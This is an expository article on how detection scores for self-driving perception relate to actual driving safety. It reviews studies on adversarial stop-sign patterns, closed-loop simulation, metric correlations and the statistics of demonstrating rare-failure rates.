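When a detector is tested on a recording, its output doesn't affect the frames that follow. On the road, if the detector finds a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, and in every later frame the pedestrian is closer and the car is moving faster than if it had braked on time.

A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 7 m/s² stops in about 14 metres, so it can avoid a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead if it brakes at once. If the detection comes half a second late, the car travels 7 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. A full second's delay raises the impact speed to about 37 km/h. A fixed test set may well hide the effect of such a delay. If the recording car's human driver braked in time, the later frames show the pedestrian in plain view of a car that has almost stopped. A detector that missed the pedestrian at first can still find the pedestrian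 in all of those frames and lose very little recall.

Feedback can also help. A car that slows down because of one uncertain detection has more time and more frames to correct a mistake.

### Tampered road signs

Research on tampering is an unusual test of the whole-system view because researchers deliberately cause severe detection errors. Since 2017, they have published patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign when attached to the sign. They have usually measured success by the share of images in which the detector failed. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) instead measured whether a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller would run the sign.

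The most effective pattern fooled its detector in 71% of images. Yet the car stopped properly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with every pattern the team tried, because the tracker always registered the sign before the car had to brake. Even when the sign was untouched, one of the detectors, YOLOv2, never found it from more than 20 metres away and found it in only 31% of images between 15 and 20 metres, but the car still stopped every time. YOLOv2's poor detection score would have been a bad guide to how the car performed this task.

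The simulation made the tracker's task easier, though. The team measured how often each detector found a real sign at each distance, then deleted detections in the simulator at random to match, which made misses independent, as with detector A. At 30 mph a car takes about 0.37 seconds to go from 20 metres away to 15, or 11 frames at 30 frames a second. At YOLOv2's rate, the chance of missing the sign in all 11 would be under 2% if the misses were independent, but it could be far higher if they came in long runs.

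The team also showed that an error the tracker usually compensates for can still be dangerous if it comes at the wrong moment. When they designed patterns with the whole driving system in mind, the share of trials in which the car ran the sign rose by around 70 percentage points.

Commercial cars also withstand many of these errors. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of method, sign and car. The overall success rate was about 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers. But the attacks worked every time in the other two combinations, so a buyer can't assume that a finished product is immune.

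The researchers attribute part of the low success rate to a memory in the cars' software. Once it has recognised a sign, it keeps that sign until the car has passed it, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary tracker usually forgets an object within three seconds. The car therefore misses a real sign only if recognition fails at every opportunity, while a phantom sign needs to appear only once. With a miss rate $m$ and a phantom rate $f$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chances are

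$$P(\text{sign missed}) = m^n, \qquad P(\text{phantom sign kept}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

The same rule applies to ordinary errors. If a car has ten chances to detect a sign and acts on any single detection, a 30% miss rate makes it miss the sign about six times in a million, while a 1% phantom rate makes it register a phantom sign nearly 10% of the time. This car needs a detector with very few false detections and can tolerate many misses. A system that waits for four detections in a row needs a detector with very few misses and can tolerate many false detections, since it already filters out brief phantoms. Precision and recall are still worth measuring for both systems, but no single way of combining them into a score suits both.

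### From a confusion matrix to a probability

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) developed a way to calculate how a detector's errors affect a particular car. They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a perception system reports each class for each true class. In their example, a car approaches a spot beside the road that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing.

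| Report | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road is a row of cells, and the car's speed is the number of cells it covers in a step. It can change speed by one unit per step. If the report is "pedestrian", the controller slows the car so that it stops just before the spot. For another object it slows to a crawl, and for nothing it speeds up. The probability of going from one combination of position and speed, $s$, to another, $s'$, is then

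$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y \in O(s,s')} C(y,x)$$

where $x$ is what is really there, $O(s,s')$ is the set of reports that lead the controller to make that move, and $C(y,x)$ is the entry in the matrix for reporting $y$ when the truth is $x$. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A standard program adds up the probabilities of all the routes through the chain that meet a stated requirement, such as "stop before the spot if there is a pedestrian, and otherwise don't stop".

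Suppose the car starts at speed 10 with just enough room to stop, so it has to slow down at every one of ten steps. At each of the first nine steps, it slows down correctly if the perception system reports either "pedestrian" or "other object", which happens with probability 12/15. At the last step, the system has to report "pedestrian", which happens with probability 10/15. The car therefore stops correctly with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%, although the system recognises the pedestrian two thirds of the time. With the same matrix, the car is much more likely to stop correctly from lower starting speeds, because it has time to recover from a wrong report.

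The example also challenges the common rule of maximising recall wherever safety matters. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stops for pedestrians more often, but it also stops more often when nobody is there, which the requirement forbids. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either measure can't satisfy all the requirements. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2022), which develops the method further, reports that which detector is a good choice depends significantly on the planner and controller.

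An ordinary confusion matrix counts each object separately, even if detecting one pedestrian in a group of five would be enough to make the car stop. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore proposed matrices that record whether the detector correctly reports that there is a pedestrian at a given distance. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, 2024) applied several versions to PointPillars on nuScenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 64% of individual pedestrians. When pedestrians were the only objects in the ring around the car, it correctly reported this in 72% of cases. But a report could count as correct if the detector found someone behind the car and missed someone in front. Dividing the ring into patches about as wide as a car lowered the figure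 to 65%.

The calculated probabilities of safe behaviour were far below the field's usual targets, which allow between one failure in a million and one in a billion. They are too pessimistic for a real car, since the calculation uses a single lidar-based detector and no tracker. They are also too optimistic in one respect, because the chain draws a new, independent report at each step and so can't include a pedestrian like the one detector B never finds. The method is more convincing for comparing detectors with a given controller than for estimating risk.

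### Models that plan without boxes

Some driving models produce no detections for a benchmark to score. In a modular system, the detector passes its boxes to a separate planner, and engineers can score those boxes. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. According to Liao and colleagues, early versions often output only the path. Developers have to judge those versions by how they drive.

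Newer end-to-end models, such as UniAD and SparseDrive, also output boxes and tracks, partly to make the models easier to interpret. Because developers train the parts together, the usual detection scores can improve while the plan gets worse, or the reverse. Liao and colleagues found this when they added their EC-IoU measure, which penalises boxes placed too far from the self-driving car, to SparseDrive's training.

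| Measure | Original training | With EC-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 52.43 | 51.46 |
| Tracking accuracy | 36.97% | 36.23% |
| Box accuracy by EC-IoU | 42.46% | 43.25% |
| Collision rate of the planned paths | 0.111% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30%, even though the nuScenes detection score (NDS) and tracking accuracy both got slightly worse. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. However, a collision here means that a planned path overlaps a road user in a nuScenes recording, where nobody reacts to the car. Box accuracy measured by EC-IoU also improved, which suggests that the choice of detection score is as much of a problem as scoring detection at all.

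Boxes from an end-to-end model are also weaker evidence than boxes from a modular one. The planner can use the network's internal features, so a correct box around a cyclist doesn't prove that the planned path accounts for the cyclist.

### The trouble with testing everything together

Defenders of component tests reply that whole-system tests are slow and hard to interpret. Schreier and colleagues needed 48 days of simulated driving, compared with an hour of scoring, and tests that long limit how many runs a team can do. In the 2023 study of stop signs, Wang and colleagues made ten runs at each of three speeds for each pattern. A pattern that caused no violations in those 30 runs could still have a true violation rate of nearly 10%.

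Most such tests take place in simulators, partly because rare situations are hard to arrange on a road. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which their simulator agreed well with physical tests, but they measured detection by filming real signs with a phone instead of relying on the simulator's artificial images. They then fed the measured detection rates into the simulation, so the credibility of their system test depended on a component test.

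A whole-system test also doesn't show which part failed. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, the detector may have missed them, the tracker may have dropped them or the planner may have braked too late, and each fault needs a different repair. Success is ambiguous too, since a very cautious planner can hide a poor detector until a software update makes the car drive faster. The study of commercial cars had this problem because it had access to the cars' displays but not their software. It inferred the memory for signs from the cars' behaviour, and calls it only one potential factor in the results.

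Engineers can combine the two approaches by working backwards from the vehicle to the detector. The chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* in Badithela's thesis gives an example. It requires the car to behave correctly towards a pedestrian at distance $d$, between 1 and 10 units, with a probability of at least $0.99(1-0.1d)$. Calculations with the controller show that this probability is at least $1.58\,TP - 0.622$, where $TP$ is the share of pedestrians the detector recognises and is at least 0.6. Requiring the second expression to be no smaller than the first gives

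$$TP \ge 1.02 - 0.063\,d$$

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 70% at a distance of 5. These numbers only illustrate the method, since the requirement lets the car behave wrongly half the time at a distance of 5. With a realistic requirement, a detection team could test against the resulting targets in minutes without driving the car, but someone would have to recalculate the targets whenever the controller changed.

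## Do higher detection scores go with fewer collisions?

An experiment could score many detectors, put each one in the same car, and count the crashes. The four views predict different results. People who trust leaderboards expect fewer crashes with higher-scoring detectors. Those who want errors weighted by danger expect a weighted score to predict crashes better than mAP does. Those who worry about distribution shift expect the link between scores and crashes to weaken when the benchmark data and the drives come from different places. Those who judge only whole systems expect that link to change with the planner.

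Researchers usually summarise such experiments with a correlation coefficient, $r$. On a graph of scores against collisions, $r$ is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they show no linear trend. A useful detection score should have a negative correlation with collisions, but the two main studies leave out the minus sign, as do the correlations below.

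### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on 3D detectors. They trained eight lidar-based designs for 72 hours each and saved each network after 36 hours and again at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. With each detector, a simulated car drove the same 36 routes in dense traffic through six towns in the CARLA simulator. Everything else in the car stayed the same, including the planner, a neural network called PlanT. The car received the location of its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so mistakes about those could not affect the results.

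The team counted collisions and recorded CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They averaged each detector's results over the 36 routes, so each detector contributed one point to each correlation.

| Score | Correlation with collisions | Correlation with Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| mAP | 0.903 | 0.805 |
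| mAP adjusted for heading errors | 0.894 | 0.742 |
| Average error of the planned path | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Error at the end of the planned path | 0.653 | 0.703 |

The last two rows are planner-based scores. PlanT plans one path from the detector's boxes and another from the labels, and the scores measure how far apart the two paths are.

When the researchers weighted mAP so that nearby objects counted for more, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, the highest in the study, but its correlation with the Driving Score fell. They explain that this weighting rewards defensive cars, which complete less of their routes. A car that hardly moves will hit very little, so a low collision count is a sign of good driving only if the car also completes much of its route.

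These results support the defenders of leaderboards and the simplest kind of danger weighting. They count against only the two planner-based scores in the table. Schreier and colleagues cite but did not test PKL, which compares the planner's probabilities for many possible positions. The path errors may have done worse because they don't distinguish safe changes of plan from dangerous ones, a fault that Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out in PKL.

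### How precise the correlation is

Sixteen detectors are a small sample, so the true correlation could differ a good deal from 0.903. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert $r$ to a quantity whose random error is roughly normal:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.903$ and $n = 16$, $z$ is 1.488 and its standard error is 0.277. The interval for $z$ is 1.488 ± 1.96 × 0.277, or 0.945 to 2.032. Converting the ends back gives a correlation between 0.74 and 0.97, which is strong even at the low end.

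It is less certain which score is best. The same calculation gives intervals of 0.75 to 0.97 for NDS, 0.87 to 0.98 for distance-weighted mAP and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average path error. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle the comparison, because all the scores describe the same 16 detectors and a lucky sample would make several of them look better at once. A proper test also needs the correlation between the scores being compared, which the paper doesn't report. The gap between 0.903 for mAP and 0.770 for the average path error is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the two scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, but not if that correlation is 0.8.

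The formula also assumes 16 independent detectors, but the study tested eight designs, each at two stages of training. If the second version of each design added no information, $n$ would be 8 and the interval for mAP would run from 0.55 to 0.98. The correct width is probably between those for $n = 8$ and $n = 16$.

### What half-trained detectors do to the result

Schreier and colleagues included the 36-hour copies, which had half the training, to get more data points and more variety in behaviour. But buyers choose among fully trained detectors. Including weaker ones widens the range of scores, which raises the correlation even if the relationship between score and collisions stays the same.

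The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, while the slope of the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.903 would fall to 0.72 in a group of detectors with half the spread, and to 0.47 in a group with a quarter of the spread. An mAP gap of a given size would be just as informative as before, but the gaps would be smaller, so chance would hide more of them.

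A more useful measure is therefore how often the detector with the higher mAP would have fewer collisions. The table below estimates this for the central estimate and both ends of the interval, assuming that the scatter around the line is normal. It gives the gap between two detectors in standard deviations of mAP across the 16 detectors.

| Gap in mAP | If $r$ is 0.74 | If $r$ is 0.903 | If $r$ is 0.97 |
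|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 58% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 1 | 78% | 93% | over 99% |
| 2 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

mAP could reliably separate a poor detector from a good one, but it would be little better than chance for choosing between two detectors near the top of a leaderboard.

A detector's collision count over 36 routes depends partly on chance, which adds scatter and weakens the correlation between detection scores and collisions. With more driving per detector, Schreier and colleagues would probably have found a somewhat stronger correlation.

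### Scores from the same drives

Schreier and colleagues logged the labels and the detector's output while each car was driving, then calculated the scores from those logs. Each detector was therefore scored on the scenes that resulted from driving with it, rather than on a fixed test set.

The scores and the collisions come from the same streets, sensor and traffic, which removes most of the distribution shift that a buyer would face. But it also means that a collision can affect the score. Suppose a car runs into a van and stays stuck behind it for two minutes. The log then contains thousands of scans of that van, so the score depends heavily on how well the detector detects one vehicle at very close range. This could raise or lower the score.

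The study is good evidence that cars crash less on drives where their detectors work better, and the argument for improving accuracy depends on this link. It is weaker evidence that a score published in advance would predict crashes. The correlation between published scores and crashes is probably lower than the one the study found, but we can't tell from the study how much lower.

### A parking test for USC

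*USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller closed-loop experiment. The paper is a later version of the one that introduced the USC score, which rewards boxes that cover the object as seen from the car and don't place it too far away. In the simulation, a car drives itself from a hand-off zone to a parking space while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car brakes fully if the detector reports an object within braking range. The team ran the simulation 100 times with each of 12 camera-only detectors, varying the lighting and the pedestrian's type, speed and timing.

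| Score | Correlation with collision rate | 95% interval for 12 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

NDS-USC is the mean of the two scores above it, and it can predict collisions better than either because they measure different failures. Liao and colleagues report that the detectors found the pedestrian in most runs, and in those runs the position of the box determined whether the car braked in time. In the other runs the detectors missed the pedestrian, and only the NDS half of the combined score reflects those misses.

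Of the 12 detectors, two were published models and the other ten were copies of one of them, PGD, after further training. Five copies were trained with the usual objective and five with one that rewards covering the whole object. The two groups had almost the same average NDS (50.7 and 50.9) but differed clearly on USC (75.7 and 78.5). If the five copies trained to cover the whole object crashed less for any reason, higher USC would correlate with fewer collisions. In that case the experiment mainly compares two training methods.

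The narrow range may also explain why mAP did worse here than in CARLA. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.90 among varied detectors falls to about 0.70 among detectors with a little under half the spread, so the two results for mAP don't contradict each other.

Chance also makes the measured collision rates uncertain. If a detector's true collision rate is 20%, for example, the rate measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

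The same team designed NDS-USC, the training objective that raises it and the simulation that tested it. The simulated car brakes for a single pedestrian by a distance rule, which suits a score based on how near the box is. NDS-USC may do equally well in dense traffic with a different planner, but an independent team should test that. Schreier and colleagues had no score of their own to promote, so their ranking of the scores is more credible on this point.

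### From a correlation to a number of crashes

It is tempting to go one step further and use a correlation to predict how many crashes a better detector would prevent. In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues do this for roadside sensors like those at the junction near Munich. They start with a junction that 20,000 vehicles enter each day, with 1.5 collisions per million vehicles, or 10.95 a year. They assume that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48. They then estimate the effect of roadside sensors, which raised the detection score by 7.5 points in their tests:

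$$\text{collisions prevented} = 0.8 \times \frac{2.34}{5} \times 7.5 = 2.81$$

The calculation uses a correlation of 0.8, chosen using the parking test as a guide, a typical spread of 5 for detection scores, and a spread of 2.34 for collisions. The result is 2.67 collisions a year, about half as many as without the sensors.

The 2.34 is the square root of 5.48, and it measures how much the number of collisions at one junction would vary from year to year by chance. The formula should instead use the spread in collision rates between cars with different detectors, which could be much larger or smaller. For a junction with one collision a year, the method predicts that the sensors would prevent 1.2 collisions a year, which is more than actually occur. The team acknowledges that the analysis relies on strong assumptions and calls it an initial estimate. A real estimate would require evidence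 that improving the detector reduces collisions, and by how much per point of detection score.

### SparseDrive's lower score and safer plans

The SparseDrive experiment comes closer to testing causation, because Liao and colleagues changed only the training objective. Adding EC-IoU lowered NDS by about one point but cut the collision rate of the planned paths by 30%. A milder version lowered NDS by 0.75 points and cut the collision rate by 22.5%.

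The paper also lists an older model, UniAD, with an NDS 2.6 points below that of the original SparseDrive and a collision rate of 0.610%, more than five times SparseDrive's. A higher NDS therefore goes with far fewer collisions when comparing these two models, but with more collisions among the three versions of SparseDrive. A newer model differs from an older one in many ways, most of which improve both detection and planning, while a change of training objective can give up some accuracy where it matters little to gain some where it matters more.

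This is a counterexample to the idea that any gain in NDS makes a car safer, but these collisions are only overlaps between planned paths and recorded traffic. They are also rare, about one path in 900 with the original training and one in 1,280 with EC-IoU, and the paper reports averages over ten training runs without a range. A closed-loop test of the same models would show whether the improvement holds when the car's decisions affect what happens next.

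### Steering errors and driving

The idea that offline scores are poor predictors of driving performance comes in large part from research on models that steer directly from camera images. These models don't output bounding boxes, so the studies compare driving performance with errors in steering or in the planned path, and their findings apply to detectors only by analogy.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to predict a steering angle and had them drive in the CARLA simulator, with an expert program controlling speed. The models' squared steering error on recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips they completed. Of two models with similar errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A single wrong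 turn ends a trip but barely changes an error averaged over hours of recordings.

When the team added images from two side cameras to the recordings, the correlation rose to 0.77. These images show the road roughly as it would look from a car heading off course. They helped because a model has to be able to recover from its own mistakes, and recordings of an expert contain few mistakes to recover from. Changing the error measure to count only errors that were large relative to the correct steering angle also helped, giving a correlation of 0.64. In 12 comparisons between versions of a model, this measure identified the version that drove best ten times, while squared error did so six times.

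The correlation of 0.39 is lower than the 0.90 for detectors partly because of which models the researchers included. Codevilla and colleagues dropped the half of their models with the worse offline scores before calculating the correlations, which narrowed the range of scores. Schreier and colleagues widened the range by including half-trained detectors. If Codevilla and colleagues halved the spread of scores by dropping those models, 0.39 would correspond to about 0.65 across all their models.

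The range of driving ability among the models can't explain everything, though. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 driving models on the same 36 routes that the detectors drove. To include bad drivers, they saved some models early in training and switched off random parts of some networks. The two error measures that had worked best in 2018 had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.805 for the detectors' mAP on those routes. Detection scores in a modular car therefore seem to track driving performance better than steering errors do in an end-to-end one, although the two studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

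Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when the model's predictions were uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network several times with different random parts switched off and recorded how much its outputs varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. They also optimised how much each error measure contributed to the score, so these figures may somewhat overstate the correlation for new models. In a small real-world test with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, the unweighted error tracked the Driving Score more closely than the weighted error did.

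Results on this question have also changed with the method. Schreier and colleagues mention a lane-keeping study that concluded offline tests could not be used for safety testing. They also mention a later replication that used better methods and found a closer relationship.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Newer offline tests check a planned path for specific faults instead of measuring its distance from what a human driver did. NAVSIM, one of the best known, takes a four-second plan and tests it against recorded traffic. It combines five parts:

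$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ scores the car on avoiding collisions that are its fault, $DAC$ on staying on the drivable road, $TTC$ on keeping enough time before a possible collision, $C$ on comfort, and $EP$ on progress along the route.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight models that had both a NAVSIM score and a Driving Score from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short CARLA routes. The combined NAVSIM score had a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, of 0.90 with the Driving Score. For the individual parts of the NAVSIM score, the correlation was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and only 0.45 for collisions.

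The study didn't count collisions, so it doesn't show that a collision score can't predict them. It used the Driving Score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision part, so that part could do little to distinguish them. With only eight models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.45 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

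The correlation for the collision part depends heavily on one model, SafeDrive, and rises to about 0.67 without it. SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight models but only the fifth-best Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises as too slow. But they also say that the version of the test they used for these eight models reports speed separately and leaves those penalties out of the Driving Score. Timeouts could still have lowered SafeDrive's score. Its rank could also be due to chance, since the same model's score can differ by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive is 5 points ahead of the model below it and 7 behind the one above.

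The combined score's correlation is also sensitive to single models. *iPad* (2025) introduces a driving model with a NAVSIM score of 91.7, close to the best of the eight, and a Driving Score of 65.0, well below the best. Adding it as a ninth model lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.83.

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven models for the older kind of score, distance from the human driver's path. Recalculating it from their table gives −0.14. Seven models are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. *iPad* lists two versions of a model called TCP with the same path error, 1.70 metres, but Driving Scores of 40.7 and 59.9.

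The eight models also differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo which found that offline error and closed-loop failures follow a regular curve within one family of models, but not across families. A company that compares versions of its own model may therefore learn more from offline scores than a buyer who compares products. But SparseDrive shows that comparisons between versions can also fail when a new version changes which errors the training penalises.

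### Too few crashes to compare

Collisions are so rare in most simulations that even counting them directly can be misleading. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran one detector at three image resolutions in a simulated car. The car braked for what it detected, while a separate program steered. It drove 155 routes three times at each resolution.

| Image width | Missed braking episodes per drive | Needless hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
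|---|---|---|---|
| 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 1.7% |
| 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 1.1% |

The car missed fewer occasions to brake as the images got sharper, as expected if it could see more. Collisions didn't fall steadily, but the collision rates correspond to only about seven, eight and five drives out of 465, and differences that small can easily arise by chance. To reliably tell a true rate of 1.5% from one of 1.1%, the team would have needed about 12,600 drives with each version.

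Pham Cong and colleagues also tested a method that uses a small image to find where an unseen object would change the car's braking, then processes those places at high resolution. It used the same detector with about a fifth of the pixels of the sharpest version. Needless hard braking fell to 3.07 instances per drive, and the share of drives with a preventable collision fell to 0.4%, or about two drives. The reduction in needless braking is statistically significant against all three versions, but the reduction in collisions is significant only against the 512-pixel one. If the reduction in collisions holds up, two cars with the same trained network could have different crash rates because of which parts of the scene each processes at high resolution.

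### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive study would score the detectors on a fixed public test set before any of them drove. It would leave out half-trained copies and include many finished detectors with similar scores, because buyers choose among detectors like these. It would test every detector with several planners, because Schreier and colleagues warn that their results depend on PlanT and that another planner might rely on other information about the objects. It would also report distance covered alongside collisions, so that a car could not score well by standing still.

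The most informative test would use pairs of detectors that the scores rank differently. If one detector has the higher mAP and the other has the higher NDS-USC, driving with each shows which score ranked them correctly by collisions. Philion and colleagues chose scenes this way when they asked people which errors looked more dangerous, but they had no crashes to compare with the answers. The test should include PKL, and nobody who invented one of the scores should run it.

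A second part could test causation directly. Researchers would make two versions of one good detector, deleting correct boxes mostly near the car in one and mostly far away in the other, in numbers that keep mAP equal. Cars using the version with nearby misses would probably crash much more often, and the size of the difference would show how much mAP's weighting of these errors matters. If cars crashed equally often with both versions, that weighting would be about right.

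A study would need about 85 detectors to narrow the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 to between 0.85 and 0.93. If driving the 36 routes once takes three days on one graphics card for each detector and planner, testing all 85 detectors with three planners would take 765 card-days. Training the detectors as Schreier and colleagues did, for 72 hours on eight cards each, would take another 2,040 card-days. With 100 cards, the driving and training would take about a month in total. Repeating the drives until the collision counts are reliable would take longer, but a large company could afford the computing.

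## Can a fixed test set reveal failures that are rare?

In Pham Cong and colleagues' simulation, about one drive in 70 ended in a preventable collision. American drivers have a fatal crash about once every three million hours of driving. A failure as rare as a fatal crash will almost certainly not appear in a few hours of recordings, so finding no such failure there is weak evidence that it can't happen.

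### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, on average $\lambda$ times an hour. The probability that it gets through $N$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda N}$. After $N$ clean hours, a tester can ask how high the failure rate could be before such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

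By the rule of three, if a system runs for $N$ hours without failing, its true failure rate is below about $3/N$ per hour with 95% confidence. With one failure in $N$ hours, the bound rises to $4.7/N$.

nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 5.6 hours in total. A detector that made no dangerous errors in any of them would have shown only that it makes fewer than about 0.5 an hour. Most of the scenes are for training, and the final test uses only 150. A detector that makes no dangerous errors in those 50 minutes could still make up to 3.6 an hour.

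NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published the latest official count of fatal crashes in June 2026, in *Quick Facts 2024*. It recorded 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024 over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The table converts this rate, and the rate for all crashes reported to the police, from miles to hours at an assumed average speed of 30 mph.

| Event | Average time between events | Clean hours needed to show a lower rate |
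|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 17,800 hours | 53,000 |
| Fatal crash | 3.0 million hours | 9.1 million |

A recording 9.1 million hours long would be 1.6 million times the length of nuScenes. The target has also moved since 2024, because deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.19 that year to 1.10 in 2025 (NHTSA, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026) and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*). If fatal crashes fell at the same pace as deaths, they now happen about once every 3.5 million hours.

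This comparison is somewhat unfair to the benchmark, because few detection errors kill anyone. Suppose one dangerous error in 10,000 led to a fatal crash. A car could then make one dangerous error every 300 hours and still match human drivers. The bound from nuScenes, about one error every two hours, would still be 160 times too loose.

The rule also applies to objects. Li and colleagues' street images contained 591 labelled children. If a detector found all of them, we could conclude only that its miss rate was below 0.5%, so it could still miss nearly one child in 200.

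A fixed test set is still useful while detectors make frequent mistakes. Even with their stricter collision check, Kaul and colleagues found 47 critical misses by three systems on nuScenes, so that test set can still reveal many failures. But a fixed test set becomes less informative as detectors improve, so it is least informative about the detectors that are good enough to sell.

### Why more frames don't help

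Labellers marked nuScenes twice a second, which gives about 40,000 frames. If a detector makes no errors on these frames, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.0075% of frames. This is equivalent to the bound of about 0.5 failures an hour, because an hour contains 7,200 frames at two frames a second, and 0.0075% of 7,200 is 0.54. Labelling ten times as many frames per second would tighten the bound per frame without changing the bound per hour.

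Even the figure of 0.0075% wrongly assumes that errors in neighbouring frames are independent. Whatever confuses a detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. In one of Kaul and colleagues' examples from nuScenes, a phantom vehicle stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 39 frames, or 19 seconds, nearly the length of a whole scene. In another, from Argoverse 2, BEVFusion missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames.

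A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number in each scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same scene. With 40,000 frames, 40 to a scene and a correlation of 0.5, the data are equivalent to about 1,950 independent frames. If errors always last for the whole scene, the data are equivalent to only 1,000 independent frames. A test with no failures is then consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3% of frames, 40 times the limit calculated by treating every frame as independent.

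To argue that a car is safe, engineers need the rate of harmful sequences of errors, which they can't get from a count of bad frames. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to build a safety case for a perception component, gives the example of a car waiting to turn left. If the detector misplaces an oncoming vehicle in several consecutive frames, the car can misjudge that vehicle's speed and pull out in front of it. The paper bounds the probability of such a sequence with a formula that uses the probabilities of error patterns in frames. The formula can differ between sets of conditions, so engineers have to justify it separately for each.

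### Driving until something happens

The obvious alternative to a fixed test set is to drive the car and count crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. If a car has a probability $R$ of getting through a mile without a failure, the number of clean miles needed to show this with confidence $C$ is

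$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

The rule of three applies to miles as well as hours. For very rare failures, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit takes about three divided by that limit in failure-free miles. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

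The 95% confidence level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would cut the distance to 64 million miles, or nearly three years for the same fleet. But measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it lies below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the fleet 400 years.

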